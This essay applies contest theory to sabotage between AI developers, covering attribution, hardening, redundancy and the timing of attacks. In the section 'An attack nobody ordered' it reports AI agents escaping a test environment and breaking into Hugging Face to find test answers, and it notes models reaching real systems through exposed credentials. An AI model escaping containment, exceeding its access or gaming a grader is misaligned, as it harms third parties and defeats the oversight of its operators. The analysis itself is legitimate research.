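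The model can include this by letting B stand for the saboteur's gain per unit of sabotage when the victim knows who attacked it. The cost of a unit becomes c + q(F − B). The saboteur wants to stay hidden if F is larger than B, and should claim the attack openly if B is larger. A state could try to get the benefits of both secrecy and attribution by admitting the attack to the victim in private and denying it in public, though any proof it offered would also help the victim justify retaliation. The discussion of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction returns to whether deterrence needs attribution at all.

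### Stuxnet

The best-known covert sabotage of a technology programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium-enrichment plant. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. MIRI likewise puts the share affected at about 11%.

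Iran's engineers had good reason to suspect ordinary faults. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2011 that Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of its centrifuges each year, so the losses were unusual mainly in happening within a few months. According to David Sanger of The New York Times, the planners wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence.

VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security company, discovered Stuxnet by accident in June 2010 while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. By then the worm had been operating for at least a year and had spread far beyond Natanz. Outside researchers needed several more months to establish its purpose.

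Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme is disputed. Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence for a serious setback was weak, since Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attacks. She also argued that the worm may have taught Iran to protect its plants better.

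The broken machines cannot explain a delay of 18 months. Losing 11% of capacity for a year reduces output by about 1.3 months' worth. A longer delay would have to come from expansion that Iran postponed, or from time its engineers spent looking for the wrong fault. Such effects are possible but much harder to measure, and the officials who gave the higher figure had an interest in the operation's success.

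Denial did not remove every penalty. Many observers took the cyber attacks on US banks between 2011 and 2013 for retaliation, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over them.

### What happens when saboteurs are named

*Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004; published in 2007 as *Sabotage in Corporate Contests*) tested the effect of identifying saboteurs in an experiment with 180 students. Groups of three competed for 30 rounds. In each round, players could pay to raise the cost of effort for either rival or both, and then chose their own effort. Some groups mixed favourites with underdogs, whose effort cost 40% more. In half the groups, players learned who had sabotaged them. The table shows how often players took an opportunity to sabotage.

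| Group | Players | Saboteur hidden | Saboteur named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equals | All | 48% | 54% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourites | 58% | 39% |
| | Underdog | 50% | 43% |
| One favourite, two underdogs | Favourite | 50% | 61% |
| | Underdogs | 70% | 49% |

Naming saboteurs reduced sabotage in the unequal groups, mainly among the two players of the same type, but not in the equal groups. There were only ten groups in each version of the experiment, so the smaller differences may well be due to chance. In theory, players should have sabotaged at every opportunity, whether or not saboteurs were named, so they were holding back even when anonymous.

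The experiment had no fines, so the only penalty for sabotage was how rivals responded. Players who knew who had sabotaged them were more likely to sabotage that rival in the next round. Players who didn't know often sabotaged all their rivals. In groups with two underdogs, an underdog sabotaged by one rival then sabotaged both rivals 58% of the time when the culprit was hidden, and 33% of the time when it was named. A state that cannot tell which of two adversaries attacked its AI project might similarly attack both.

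Retaliation can also escalate. In *Vendettas*, Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) gave two players a starting chance of winning a prize. The players take turns and may pay to steal part of what the other has, until both stop or nothing is left to steal (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025, *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*). Bolle and colleagues found that feuds brought players to the worst possible outcome in two thirds of cases, even though purely self-interested players should not strike back.

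However, fear of a feud can prevent one. In *Pointless vendettas* (2009), two groups of four could pay to reduce each other's earnings over ten rounds. They had nothing to gain from this and did it only 13% of the time. Karakostas and colleagues combined 95 studies of destructive behaviour that brought no financial gain. Destruction was less frequent when others could observe it, but vendetta games had the highest rate, at 60% of decisions.

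The penalty F therefore often depends on what a rival decides to do, rather than being fixed. If retaliation will provoke more retaliation, it harms the victim too, so the victim may not respond to an attack even when it knows who was responsible. A saboteur that anticipates this will expect a smaller penalty, however high its chance q of being caught.

### Hiding the standings and the number of rivals

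Competitors can also make sabotage less attractive by hiding who is ahead. In the earlier example with outputs of 50, 30 and 20, the weakest competitor gained 6.7 percentage points by halving the leader's output and 3.5 by halving the runner-up's. If it cannot tell them apart and picks at random, it gains 5.1 on average. If the prize is worth 100, an attack that costs 6 is therefore worthwhile only if the saboteur knows who is ahead.

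Stäbler lists concealing interim standings among the known remedies for sabotage, citing 2013 work by Gürtler and co-authors. Concealment may also encourage early effort, since a competitor that expects to be sabotaged for leading has a reason not to lead. AI developers can conceal their position by not releasing their best models, but a rival that cannot see the standings may overestimate their lead.

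In Stäbler's model, hiding the number of rivals leaves average effort and average sabotage unchanged but raises the output that survives sabotage. The gain comes from cases where a competitor has no rivals but doesn't know it. If it knew, it would make no effort, because it would be certain to win. Instead it works hard, and nobody sabotages its output.

The experimental results matched the prediction. Groups had three or five potential members, each with a 25% or 75% chance of taking part, so a participant's chance of being alone ranged from 0.4% to 56%. Concealment raised total surviving output except where that chance was 0.4%. It did not reduce average sabotage, which rose slightly in one of the four versions. Concealment is therefore a poor remedy for AI rivalry, where the main developers know of each other and some people would not count more effort as a gain.

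### Accidents that look like attacks

Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tested the effect of such cover in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*. They paired 40 students, who earned money by rating advertisements and could then destroy some of their partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. When partners could see exactly what had happened, 8.5% of decisions were destructive, compared with 39.4% when random losses made it hard to tell.

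Fear of retaliation explains some of the difference, but probably not all. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, found that people destroyed more money when chance might have destroyed it anyway, even though they played only once and no one could retaliate. Their consciences seem to have troubled them less. Neither experiment offered a prize, so the results are better evidence about people's scruples than about their strategy.

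MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. So they would probably notice serious interference and might lose only some progress. It is harder to tell sabotage from a fault.

Suppose a country's AI programme has 20 serious failures a year from ordinary causes, and a rival causes two more. Investigators recognise sabotage 80% of the time, but also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage 10% of the time. On average, they will report 1.6 real attacks and misreport 2 ordinary failures as attacks, so most of their accusations will be wrong. If the country retaliates against its main rival after a single report, a rival that sabotages nothing still has an 88% chance of suffering retaliation within the year, compared with 99.5% for one that carries out both attacks. The threat of retaliation is therefore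 a weak deterrent, because a rival that refrains from sabotage is only slightly less likely to be punished. These numbers are invented, but the problem will arise wherever accidents greatly outnumber attacks.

### An attack nobody ordered

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company did not know which model powered it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

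*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated with one another and 684 joined the attack, though nobody had told them to. They believed that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI was slow to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, when it discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

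The victim noticed the damage within days, but identifying the culprit depended heavily on two companies comparing their records. A government would be much less willing to open its records to a foreign rival that accused it of an attack.

This was not sabotage as contest models define it, because nobody at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face or stood to gain from it. But it could easily have looked like sabotage if the victim had been a competing laboratory in another country. It also gives real saboteurs a new excuse, because a state accused of an attack can now reply that its AI agents acted on their own. The victim must then show that the attack was intended, as well as who carried it out. If victims could show intent in only half the cases where they identified the attacker, q in the example would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and sabotage would rise from 0.67 units to 1.5.

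The victim could instead punish the operator whether or not it intended the sabotage. This would remove the excuse and give developers a strong reason to contain their agents. Within one country, courts could impose the penalty as damages. Between states, the penalty might be a retaliatory attack, and a government that had neither ordered nor known about the sabotage might well see that as the first attack.

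Agents may themselves respond to the risk of being caught. In Graber's model, no agent attacks unless its confidence that the grader checks how answers were obtained exceeds

h / (h + r)

where h is the hazard the agents perceive in attacking and r measures how far they can alter the record that the grader sees. If r is 3, raising h from 1 to 3 lifts the threshold from 25% to 50%. The model covers the several hundred agents that joined in, and does not explain the discoveries by a small number of leading agents that made the attack possible. Greater perceived risk might therefore have kept most of the agents out without preventing the break-in.

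## Spending on attack and on defence

A developer that fears sabotage can also spend money to make its project harder to disrupt. Economists study this choice with models of attack and defence. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models an economy that divides its resources among production, weapons for taking what others have, and fortifications for keeping one's own. It focuses especially on the conditions under which nobody buys weapons and all property is secure.

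In a race, both sides want the same prize, and each can get closer to it by producing more. In an attack and defence contest, the defender already has what is at stake, and neither side's spending creates anything. The two sides may also value the target differently, because an attacker's gain from destroying a project need not equal the owner's loss.

### One target

Suppose a project is worth 100 to its owner, and destroying it is worth 50 to an attacker. If the attacker spends a and the defender spends d, the attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d). Each side keeps spending until one more unit would add only one unit of expected value:

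attacker: 50 × d/(a + d)² = 1

defender: 100 × a/(a + d)² = 1

Together these give d = 2a. The defender spends 22.2, the attacker spends 11.1, and the attack succeeds one time in three. The defender nets 44.4 and the attacker nets 5.6.

The values of 100 and 50 are invented, but they could come from a race. If three equal developers compete for a prize of 300, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 100. If one project is destroyed, its owner loses that 100, and the other two developers each gain 50 because their chances rise to one half. In a two-developer race for 200, the attacker would gain the full 100 that the victim lost. Each side would then spend 25, and the attack would succeed half the time.

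### Three sites

Suppose the project has three sites, and each independently falls to an attack one time in three. If losing any one site stops the project, it survives only when all three hold, which happens 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). If the project can continue with any one site, it fails only when all three fall, which happens 4% of the time (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3).

These figures assume that each side spends as much on every site as it would on a single one, which neither would do. If the defender must hold all three sites, it would spend 66.7 for a 30% chance of keeping something worth 100. If the defender needs to hold only one, the attacker would spend 33.3 for a 4% chance of gaining 50.

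In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) worked out how much each side would spend when the defender must hold every site. Protecting one site is useful only if the other two hold, which happens 44% of the time. Attacking a site is useful only if the attacks on the other two fail, since the attacker needs just one success. Both sides therefore spend 44% as much per site as they would in a single-site contest, or 9.9 for the defender and 4.9 for the attacker. The defender still outspends the attacker two to one, so the project's chance of survival stays at 30%, but the defender's expected gain after spending is now zero.

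If the project needs only one site to survive, the attacker, rather than the defender, must win everywhere. It attacks only one time in four, spending 4.9 on each site, while the defender always spends 2.5 on each. The project fails 7% of the time instead of 4%, because the defender spends less on protection.

| Project | Defender spends | Attacker spends, on average | Project survives | Defender nets | Attacker nets |
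|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 22.2 | 11.1 | 67% | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Three sites, all needed | 29.6 | 14.8 | 30% | 0 | 20.4 |
| Three sites, any one enough | 7.4 | 3.7 | 93% | 85.2 | 0 |

The table leaves out the cost of building the sites. Two spare sites raise the defender's net payoff by 40.7, so they are worth building if they cost less than about 20 each.

With n sites that must all hold, the defender always defends only if

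value to defender ≥ (n − 1) × value to attacker

In the example, three sites are exactly at this limit. With a fourth, a defender that spent according to the marginal conditions would lose 6.6 on average, so it does better to leave every site unprotected one time in three. The project then survives only 21% of the time. Clark and Konrad found that a defender with many points to protect makes no net gain, even if defence has the advantage at each of them.

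*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) gives the formulas for these results. Its printed formula for the defender's spending beyond the limit omits a factor, the target's value to the defender, but its numerical predictions include it.

### Whether attackers spread their effort

In the ratio form, an attacker that needs only one success should still attack every site, because the first units spent on each site are the most effective. If the side that spends more on a site is certain to win it, the attacker should instead choose one site at random and ignore the rest, while the defender still has to protect them all. With three sites and the same values as before, the project then survives 33% of the time, so the two forms differ much more in the pattern of attacks than in the result.

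Kovenock and colleagues tested both forms in an experiment with 96 students and four targets. When the higher spender was certain to win, more than 80% of the time attackers chose at most one target, as predicted. In the ratio form, they were predicted to attack all four, which would have earned them more, but they did so only 28% of the time and attacked just one almost 45% of the time. The researchers suggest that attackers may have focused on needing only one success.

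Both sides also spent more than predicted. In one version of the ratio form, defenders protecting a prize worth 200 were predicted to break even but lost 14 on average. A government planning its defences should therefore not assume that an attacker will spread its effort evenly or stop when further attacks become unprofitable.

### Where to put the spares

Most AI projects have some essential parts and some that have substitutes. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, found that a defender does better with a spare for each part than with a complete second system. Suppose a project needs a data centre, a power supply and a control system, and each has a two-in-three chance of surviving. If every part has a spare, the project has a 70% chance of surviving. If the owner instead builds two complete projects, the chance that at least one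 survives is only 50%. Both arrangements use the same number of parts, but a working power supply in one separate project can't be combined with a working data centre in the other.

Hausken (2008), in *Strategic defense and attack for reliability systems*, also showed that enough spares for every part protect the defender as fully as possible, however many different parts the system needs. In practice, some parts are very hard to duplicate. A training run that uses chips at three sites at once may stop when one site fails, but three data centres answering users' questions can often take over each other's work.

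The model can also describe partial damage, such as that at Natanz, which kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet. Hausken gives the example of a road that stays 65% open, which could mean either a 65% chance that all traffic gets through or a certainty that 65% of it does. A risk-neutral data centre owner would be indifferent between the computing equivalents of these two cases only if the value of computing power were proportional to its amount. This is roughly true of a service sold to customers, but less so in a race where the first to finish takes nearly everything.

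The assumption that sites fall independently matters even more. Suppose that half the time a single event, such as a war or a flaw in shared software, determines whether all three sites fall or all three survive. At the original one-in-three chance, a project that needs only one site then fails 19% of the time instead of 4%. A project that needs all three survives 48% of the time instead of 30%, because the sites tend to fall together. Three data centres running the same software in the same country may therefore provide much less security than their number suggests.

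### What hardening costs in research

Money spent on hardening cannot be spent on research. In the invented example below, a developer splits 40 between research and hardening. The attacker spends a fixed amount, and the ratio form determines what share of the research survives on average. Each row shows the split that preserves the most research.

| Attacker spends | Hardening | Research | Share that survives | Surviving research |
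|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 2.5 | 7.8 | 32.2 | 76% | 24.4 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 27.6 | 55% | 15.3 |
| 40 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 29% | 6.9 |

When the attacker spends 10, the developer gives up 12.4 of research to pay for hardening and loses another 12.4 to the attack. The two losses are equal in every row, so counting only the damage from the attack misses half of the developer's total loss.

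The ratio form exaggerates the need for some hardening, because under it even the smallest attack on an unprotected project is certain to succeed. Hausken discusses an alternative in which the chance of success depends on the difference between the two sides' spending. An unprotected target then sometimes survives, which is more realistic if its basic design is sturdy or the attacker isn't very determined. Under this form, a developer facing a weak threat might reasonably spend nothing on hardening.

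### Preventing an attack or moving it elsewhere

Hardening can prevent an attack if the attacker sees it before deciding whether to attack. In the single-target example, the first unit of attack is worth 50/d to the attacker, where d is the defender's spending, so attacking no longer pays once the defender has spent 50. If the defender spends that much openly before the attacker chooses, it nets 50, compared with 44.4 when neither side sees the other's choice. This outcome resembles the peaceful one that Grossman and Kim studied, in which nobody invests in weapons, but it still costs the defender half the project's value.

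In this model, full deterrence is worth paying for only if the attacker's gain is at most half the defender's loss. If the target were worth 80 to the attacker, the defender would have to spend 80 to deter an attack and would net 20. If it instead spent 31 and accepted a 38% risk of losing the project, it would net 31 on average. In a two-developer race, the attacker's gain can equal the victim's loss, so hardening is less likely to prevent attacks between two close rivals than in a larger field.

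An attacker that finds one target too well protected may choose another. Suppose two developers each spend 20 on hardening, and an attacker with 10 to spend picks one of them at random. The attack succeeds a third of the time, so each developer faces a risk of one in six. If one developer doubles its hardening to 40, the attacker will choose the other, whose risk rises to one in three. The extra 20 protects the developer that spent it, but the chance that one of the two loses a project is still one in three. If the second developer also spends 40, that chance falls to one in five.

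Each developer may therefore spend more on hardening than is best for the group, since hardening partly works by diverting attacks to others. But when hardening protects others, for example by fixing a flaw in software that all the developers use, each developer has too little reason to pay for it.

Attackers can also switch between targets within the same project. Better computer security does little for a developer whose power supply is exposed, so developers should compare their weakest points before strengthening parts that are already well protected. For states, hardening might also undermine deterrence by making threats of sabotage less credible, a question taken up in the discussion of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

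### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026, which left Amazon with months of repairs, tested how well commercial data centres withstand a military attack. Amazon builds its cloud regions from at least three separate zones so that services can survive the loss of one. If each zone has a two-in-three chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, at least two of three will survive 74% of the time. But the risks to the zones in the Emirates were not independent, because Iran was attacking them in a single campaign, and its drones damaged two of the three.

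Hausken allows the costs of attack and defence to differ from target to target. An underground railway is expensive to defend and cheap to attack because it is so spread out, while the opposite is true of a facility deep inside a mountain. A large data centre above ground is more like the railway, because it is hard to hide and impossible to move. By most estimates, common Iranian attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars, while a large data centre can cost hundreds of millions or more.

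The owner also can't buy all the protection it needs. A company can pay for stronger buildings, spare equipment and distant copies of its data, but only governments normally operate air defences. A model of kinetic attacks should therefore include the state as another defender, with its own valuation of the site. A government may value a foreign company's data centre much less than the company does, especially when it also needs its missiles to protect cities.

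The strikes are strong evidence that redundancy within one region is not enough in a war. They are weaker evidence about an attack on a leading AI project in the United States or China, because the target would be much further from the attacker and better defended, and the risk of retaliation would be much greater.

### Cheaper cyber attacks

AI is also changing the cost of attacks on computer networks. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, although the designers had not deliberately left a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

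*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute took five months to design, build and secure the network, with help from a security company. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A successful attack therefore cost about 60% less with the newer model.

The table shows the effect of cheaper attacks in the single-target example. The project is still worth 100 to the defender, and destroying it is still worth 50 to the attacker.

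| Cost of a unit of attack | Cost of a unit of defence | Defender spends | Attacker spends | Attack succeeds | Defender nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33% | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 12.5 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 83% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33% | 44.4 |

The defender spends more when attacks become slightly cheaper, but less when they become very cheap, because extra protection then achieves little. A fall in a developer's security budget therefore doesn't prove that the developer feels safe. If defence becomes cheaper at the same rate as attack, nothing changes.

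The institute's results do not show how far the balance has shifted. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network. Real defenders could notice an intruder during those 15 hours and shut it out. Breaking into a company's network also differs from disrupting its AI training. Still, a state could repeat a $168 attack thousands of times for less than the price of many weapons, and its models would not need the safeguards of a public product.

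Some evidence suggests that attackers have gained more than defenders so far. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. That was in September, when software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The centre said that cheap open models and ready-made hacking software were reducing attackers' costs, but that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. Organisations can still make themselves considerably harder to attack by fixing those weaknesses.

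### Security at AI companies

The most widely used scale for AI companies' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The scale has five levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND expected that reaching the top level would take years and probably require help from national security agencies.

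Companies have set lower targets. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights, but did not claim it could stop the most capable states. AI companies have also had trouble containing their own models. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents did not involve intruders, so they do not show how well the companies protect their weights from theft.

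RAND's scale measures protection against theft, so a company could reach the top level and still lose a data centre to a drone. Some measures reduce one danger but increase the other. If a developer keeps copies of its weights at three sites, a saboteur must destroy all three, but a thief can steal the weights from any of them. With the original one-in-three chance of a successful attack at each site, the developer would lose every copy 4% of the time, but would keep the weights secret only 30% of the time.

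## Sabotage in a race with several stages

In the models so far, a single contest decides the winner. AI development takes years, and rivals can watch each other's progress and respond to it, so a saboteur must also decide when to attack. Economists model this as a race with several stages, in which the first competitor to complete them all wins the prize. For an AI developer, the stages might be building a data centre, training a model and using that model to automate research.

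### Staged races without sabotage

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models races in which technical progress depends partly on luck. In its main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows.

An invented example in the ratio form gives the same results. A and B race for a prize of 100. Each stage is a separate contest, and its winner moves one stage closer to the finish.

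| Stages left for A and B | A spends on this stage | B spends on this stage | A nets from here on | B nets from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 and 2 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 67.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18 | 18 |

In the second row, A gets 100 if it wins the stage. If it loses, it faces a level contest worth only 25 to it, so its prize gap is 75. If B wins the stage, it gets only that level contest, so its gap is 25, and it spends a third as much as A.

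People follow this pattern only in part. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* reports a laboratory test in which competitors who were level invested more near the end of the race, as in the table. But leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Modellers should therefore not assume that an AI developer will give up once it falls behind.

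If sabotage is possible in the example, the leader has the stronger motive for it. When A has one stage left and B has two, A would gain 29.9 by setting B back a stage, because B would then have almost no reason to continue. B would gain 16.4 by setting A back a stage. However, *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* looked for sabotage by leaders in a two-stage tournament between professional teams, and its results did not support the prediction.

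### Late attacks and early restraint

A leader with two rivals is more exposed, because both can attack it at once. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009) models three players who compete over two rounds. In each round, a player can take one step forward at no cost and can also push one rival a step back at a cost. Everyone sees the standings between the rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins, and ties are decided by chance.

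The table shows what each player nets in the final round for a hypothetical prize of 100, when an act of sabotage costs 5.

| Positions before the final round | First nets | Second nets | Third nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All level | 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Two level, the third one step behind | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| One leads by one step, the others level | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| One leads by two steps, the others level | 45 | 20 | 20 |
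| One leads by three steps or more | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A player one step ahead of two level rivals does as badly as one who is hopelessly behind, because both rivals attack the leader, who can't make up two lost steps in one round. If all three start level, a player who works in the first round while the others wait will net nothing instead of 28.3. So nobody works or sabotages in the first round, even though work is free. In the second round all three work, and each also pushes one rival back. Together they take three steps and undo all three, whereas they would have taken six without sabotage.

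Gürtler and Münster found the same restraint in a more general model with three or more players, any number of rounds and rising costs of effort. Sabotage in the last round cancels out any lead, just as it cancels out differences in ability in Münster's one-round model, so no player puts effort into gaining an early lead.

### Removing the weakest first

In an early round, a saboteur can do better by attacking the weakest rival than by following the usual advice to attack the strongest. Being slightly behind is an advantage when only one round is left. In the second row of the table, the two front-runners attack each other in the final round, and the player behind them then pushes one of them back again and wins half the time.

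With two rounds left, the front-runners can prevent this. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster describe, everyone works in the first round and each front-runner usually attacks the underdog. With a prize of 100 and a sabotage cost of 5, each front-runner does so 90% of the time, while the underdog attacks each of them only 8% of the time. One successful attack usually leaves the underdog two steps behind and out of the contest. The underdog's expected net payoff is about 0.4, and each front-runner's is 40. If only the final round remained, the underdog would expect 45 and each front-runner 20.

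Similarly, two leading AI developers might both try to keep a promising newcomer from getting chips, even though each regards the other as its main rival. They would have to do so while the newcomer was still weak.

### When restraint breaks down

Early restraint depends on four conditions. The most important for AI is that no player can gain a lead its rivals can't overcome. If one round of work could put a player three steps ahead, that player would win whatever its rivals did, so everyone would have reason to work from the start. Chowdhury and Gürtler attach the same condition to the result, since sabotage is pointless once the winner is certain.

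This mechanism also requires at least three players. With two, each player works and sabotages in both rounds, so the mechanism would not produce early restraint in a race between only the United States and China. Players must also be able to see the standings, or they would not know whom to attack. Finally, only the winner can receive a prize. If everyone except the last-placed player won something, players would attack whoever was lagging.

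Even when all four conditions hold, the game has another equilibrium besides restraint, in which everybody works in the first round because they expect a different pattern of attacks in the second. Gürtler and Münster consider it less plausible, since the player in front is the obvious target.

*Rational self-sabotage* (Gürtler and Münster, 2013), by the same researchers, adds the assumption that being sabotaged is unpleasant in itself. Players then help their rivals early on and even sabotage themselves, to avoid being the leader in the final stage. Wounded pride may matter little to a company, but an attack on a data centre could kill staff or expose customers' data, as well as set back the company's progress. Still, a developer that shares its research with competitors probably has other reasons, such as attracting staff.

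Experiments support the milder version of the theory. *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) reports three-person contests in which players who led before the final round suffered more sabotage than the others, and the prospect of being sabotaged made players work less early on. Hiding the interim standings increased productive effort. However, the participants could lose only a modest sum, and a government that believed its survival was at stake might press ahead even if leading made it a target.

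### Delay, lost progress and permanent denial

A model of a race with several stages must specify how an attack affects the victim's timetable. An attack can delay the project, which later resumes where it left off. It can also destroy progress, so that the victim has to repeat work, or permanently prevent the victim from finishing.

For delay, suppose a leader finishes at a rate of 0.5 a year and a follower at 0.25. At constant rates like these, the leader would take two years on average and the follower four, and time already spent does not bring the finish any closer. The leader finishes first with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. If an attack shuts the leader down for T years, this becomes

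leader's chance = L/(L + F) × e^(−F × T)

where L and F are the two rates. The second factor is the chance that the follower does not finish during the outage. For a one-year outage it is 78%, so the leader's chance falls from 67% to 52%. An outage of three months would cut it only to 63%, and one of two years to 40%.

An outage helps the follower only if the follower can use the time. If F were 0.05, the same one-year outage would reduce the leader's chance from 91% to 86%. If the attacker had no project of its own and merely wanted to stop the leader, F would be zero, and the leader would still finish, but a year later.

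To see the effect of lost progress, suppose A and B work at equal rates, and A has one stage left while B has two. To win, B must complete two stages before A completes one, which happens a quarter of the time, so A's chance of winning is 75%. Setting A back a stage evens the race and cuts A's chance to 50%. The table compares this with other attacks on A, assuming that a new stage takes a year on average.

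| Attack on A | A's chance of finishing first |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Three-month outage | 68% |
| One-year outage | 46% |
| One stage lost, repeated at the original speed | 50% |
| One stage lost, repeated four times as fast | 68% |
| Permanent denial | 0% |

Losing a stage does about as much harm as an outage that lasts as long as it takes to repeat the stage. If A has kept its methods and can repeat the stage in three months on average, an attack that destroys a year's work delays it by little more than three months.

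### What survives an attack on an AI project

Most attacks on AI development would cause delay or a limited loss of progress. Destroying a data centre removes computing power, but if copies of the model's weights and code exist elsewhere, the developer can resume once it finds other machines. Corrupting a training run may waste months of work if the developer notices the damage late and has to return to an old saved version.

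Erasing every copy of a finished model would set the developer back a whole stage. But its staff would still know which methods worked and which failed, and it might still have the data, so the second attempt should be quicker than the first if the computers are still available. An attack that also destroyed the computers would be much worse, because the developer would have to wait for new machines before starting again.

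Permanent denial is much harder because the knowledge is spread across many people and published papers. A lasting chip shortage comes closer, though it would usually slow a developer rather than stop it. In the first timing example, permanently halving the leader's rate would cut its chance of winning to 50%, which is slightly more harmful than the one-year outage. If the victim found another supplier after three years, the shortage would only have delayed it.

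An attacker can also prevent a project from finishing, rather than only delay it, by striking again each time it restarts. But the attacker must find the rebuilt project and get past its improved defences every time. A model that treats one successful strike as the end of a rival's programme leaves all of this out and will greatly overestimate the effect of sabotage.

### The present gap and automated research

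How much a delay matters depends on how close the competitors are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. This is a rough guide to the distance between AI developers, because it leaves out unreleased models and being three months behind on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean finishing a race three months later.

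Suppose, though, that a leader expects to finish three months before its rival, and that each side's finishing date varies by chance with a standard deviation of six months. The leader then finishes first 64% of the time, and a three-month outage on its side would make the race even. If the leader were a year ahead, the same outage would cut its chance of finishing first only from 92% to 86%. The time needed to repair a badly damaged data centre could therefore decide the race when the gap is as short as three months.

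Automated research could shorten the time available for an attack. Suppose a leader has 12 months of work left at today's speed when its AI takes over most of the research and makes it four times as fast. The leader will now finish in three months. A rival that needs four months to notice the change, decide what to do and prepare an attack will be too late. If the rival is three months behind and later gets the same acceleration, it will reach automation just as the leader finishes. The gap will still be three months, but the leader will now do a year's work at the old speed in that time.

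Acceleration also changes which attacks are worth making. The leader could repeat three months of lost work in about three weeks, but a three-month shutdown of its computers would still delay it by three months. It might also stop more of the research than before, because human researchers can do some work without a data centre and AI researchers can't.

Rivals who expect this would attack before the leader automates its research, while they can still catch up. Proposals to make automated research a red line, discussed under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, address the same problem. Early restraint also becomes less likely, because if one breakthrough can put a developer out of its rivals' reach, making that breakthrough first may be the best way to avoid sabotage.

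### When a leader should hide progress

A leader should hide a lead that its rivals can still overturn. In the three-player game, a visible lead of one step before the final round is worth nothing. If the rivals instead believe everyone is level, and each of the three attacks a different player, everyone loses one step, so the secret leader stays ahead and nets 95. But revealing a lead that rivals cannot overturn gives them a reason to stop both attacking and competing. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), firms compete vigorously when they are nearly even, but the others drop out once one is far enough ahead.

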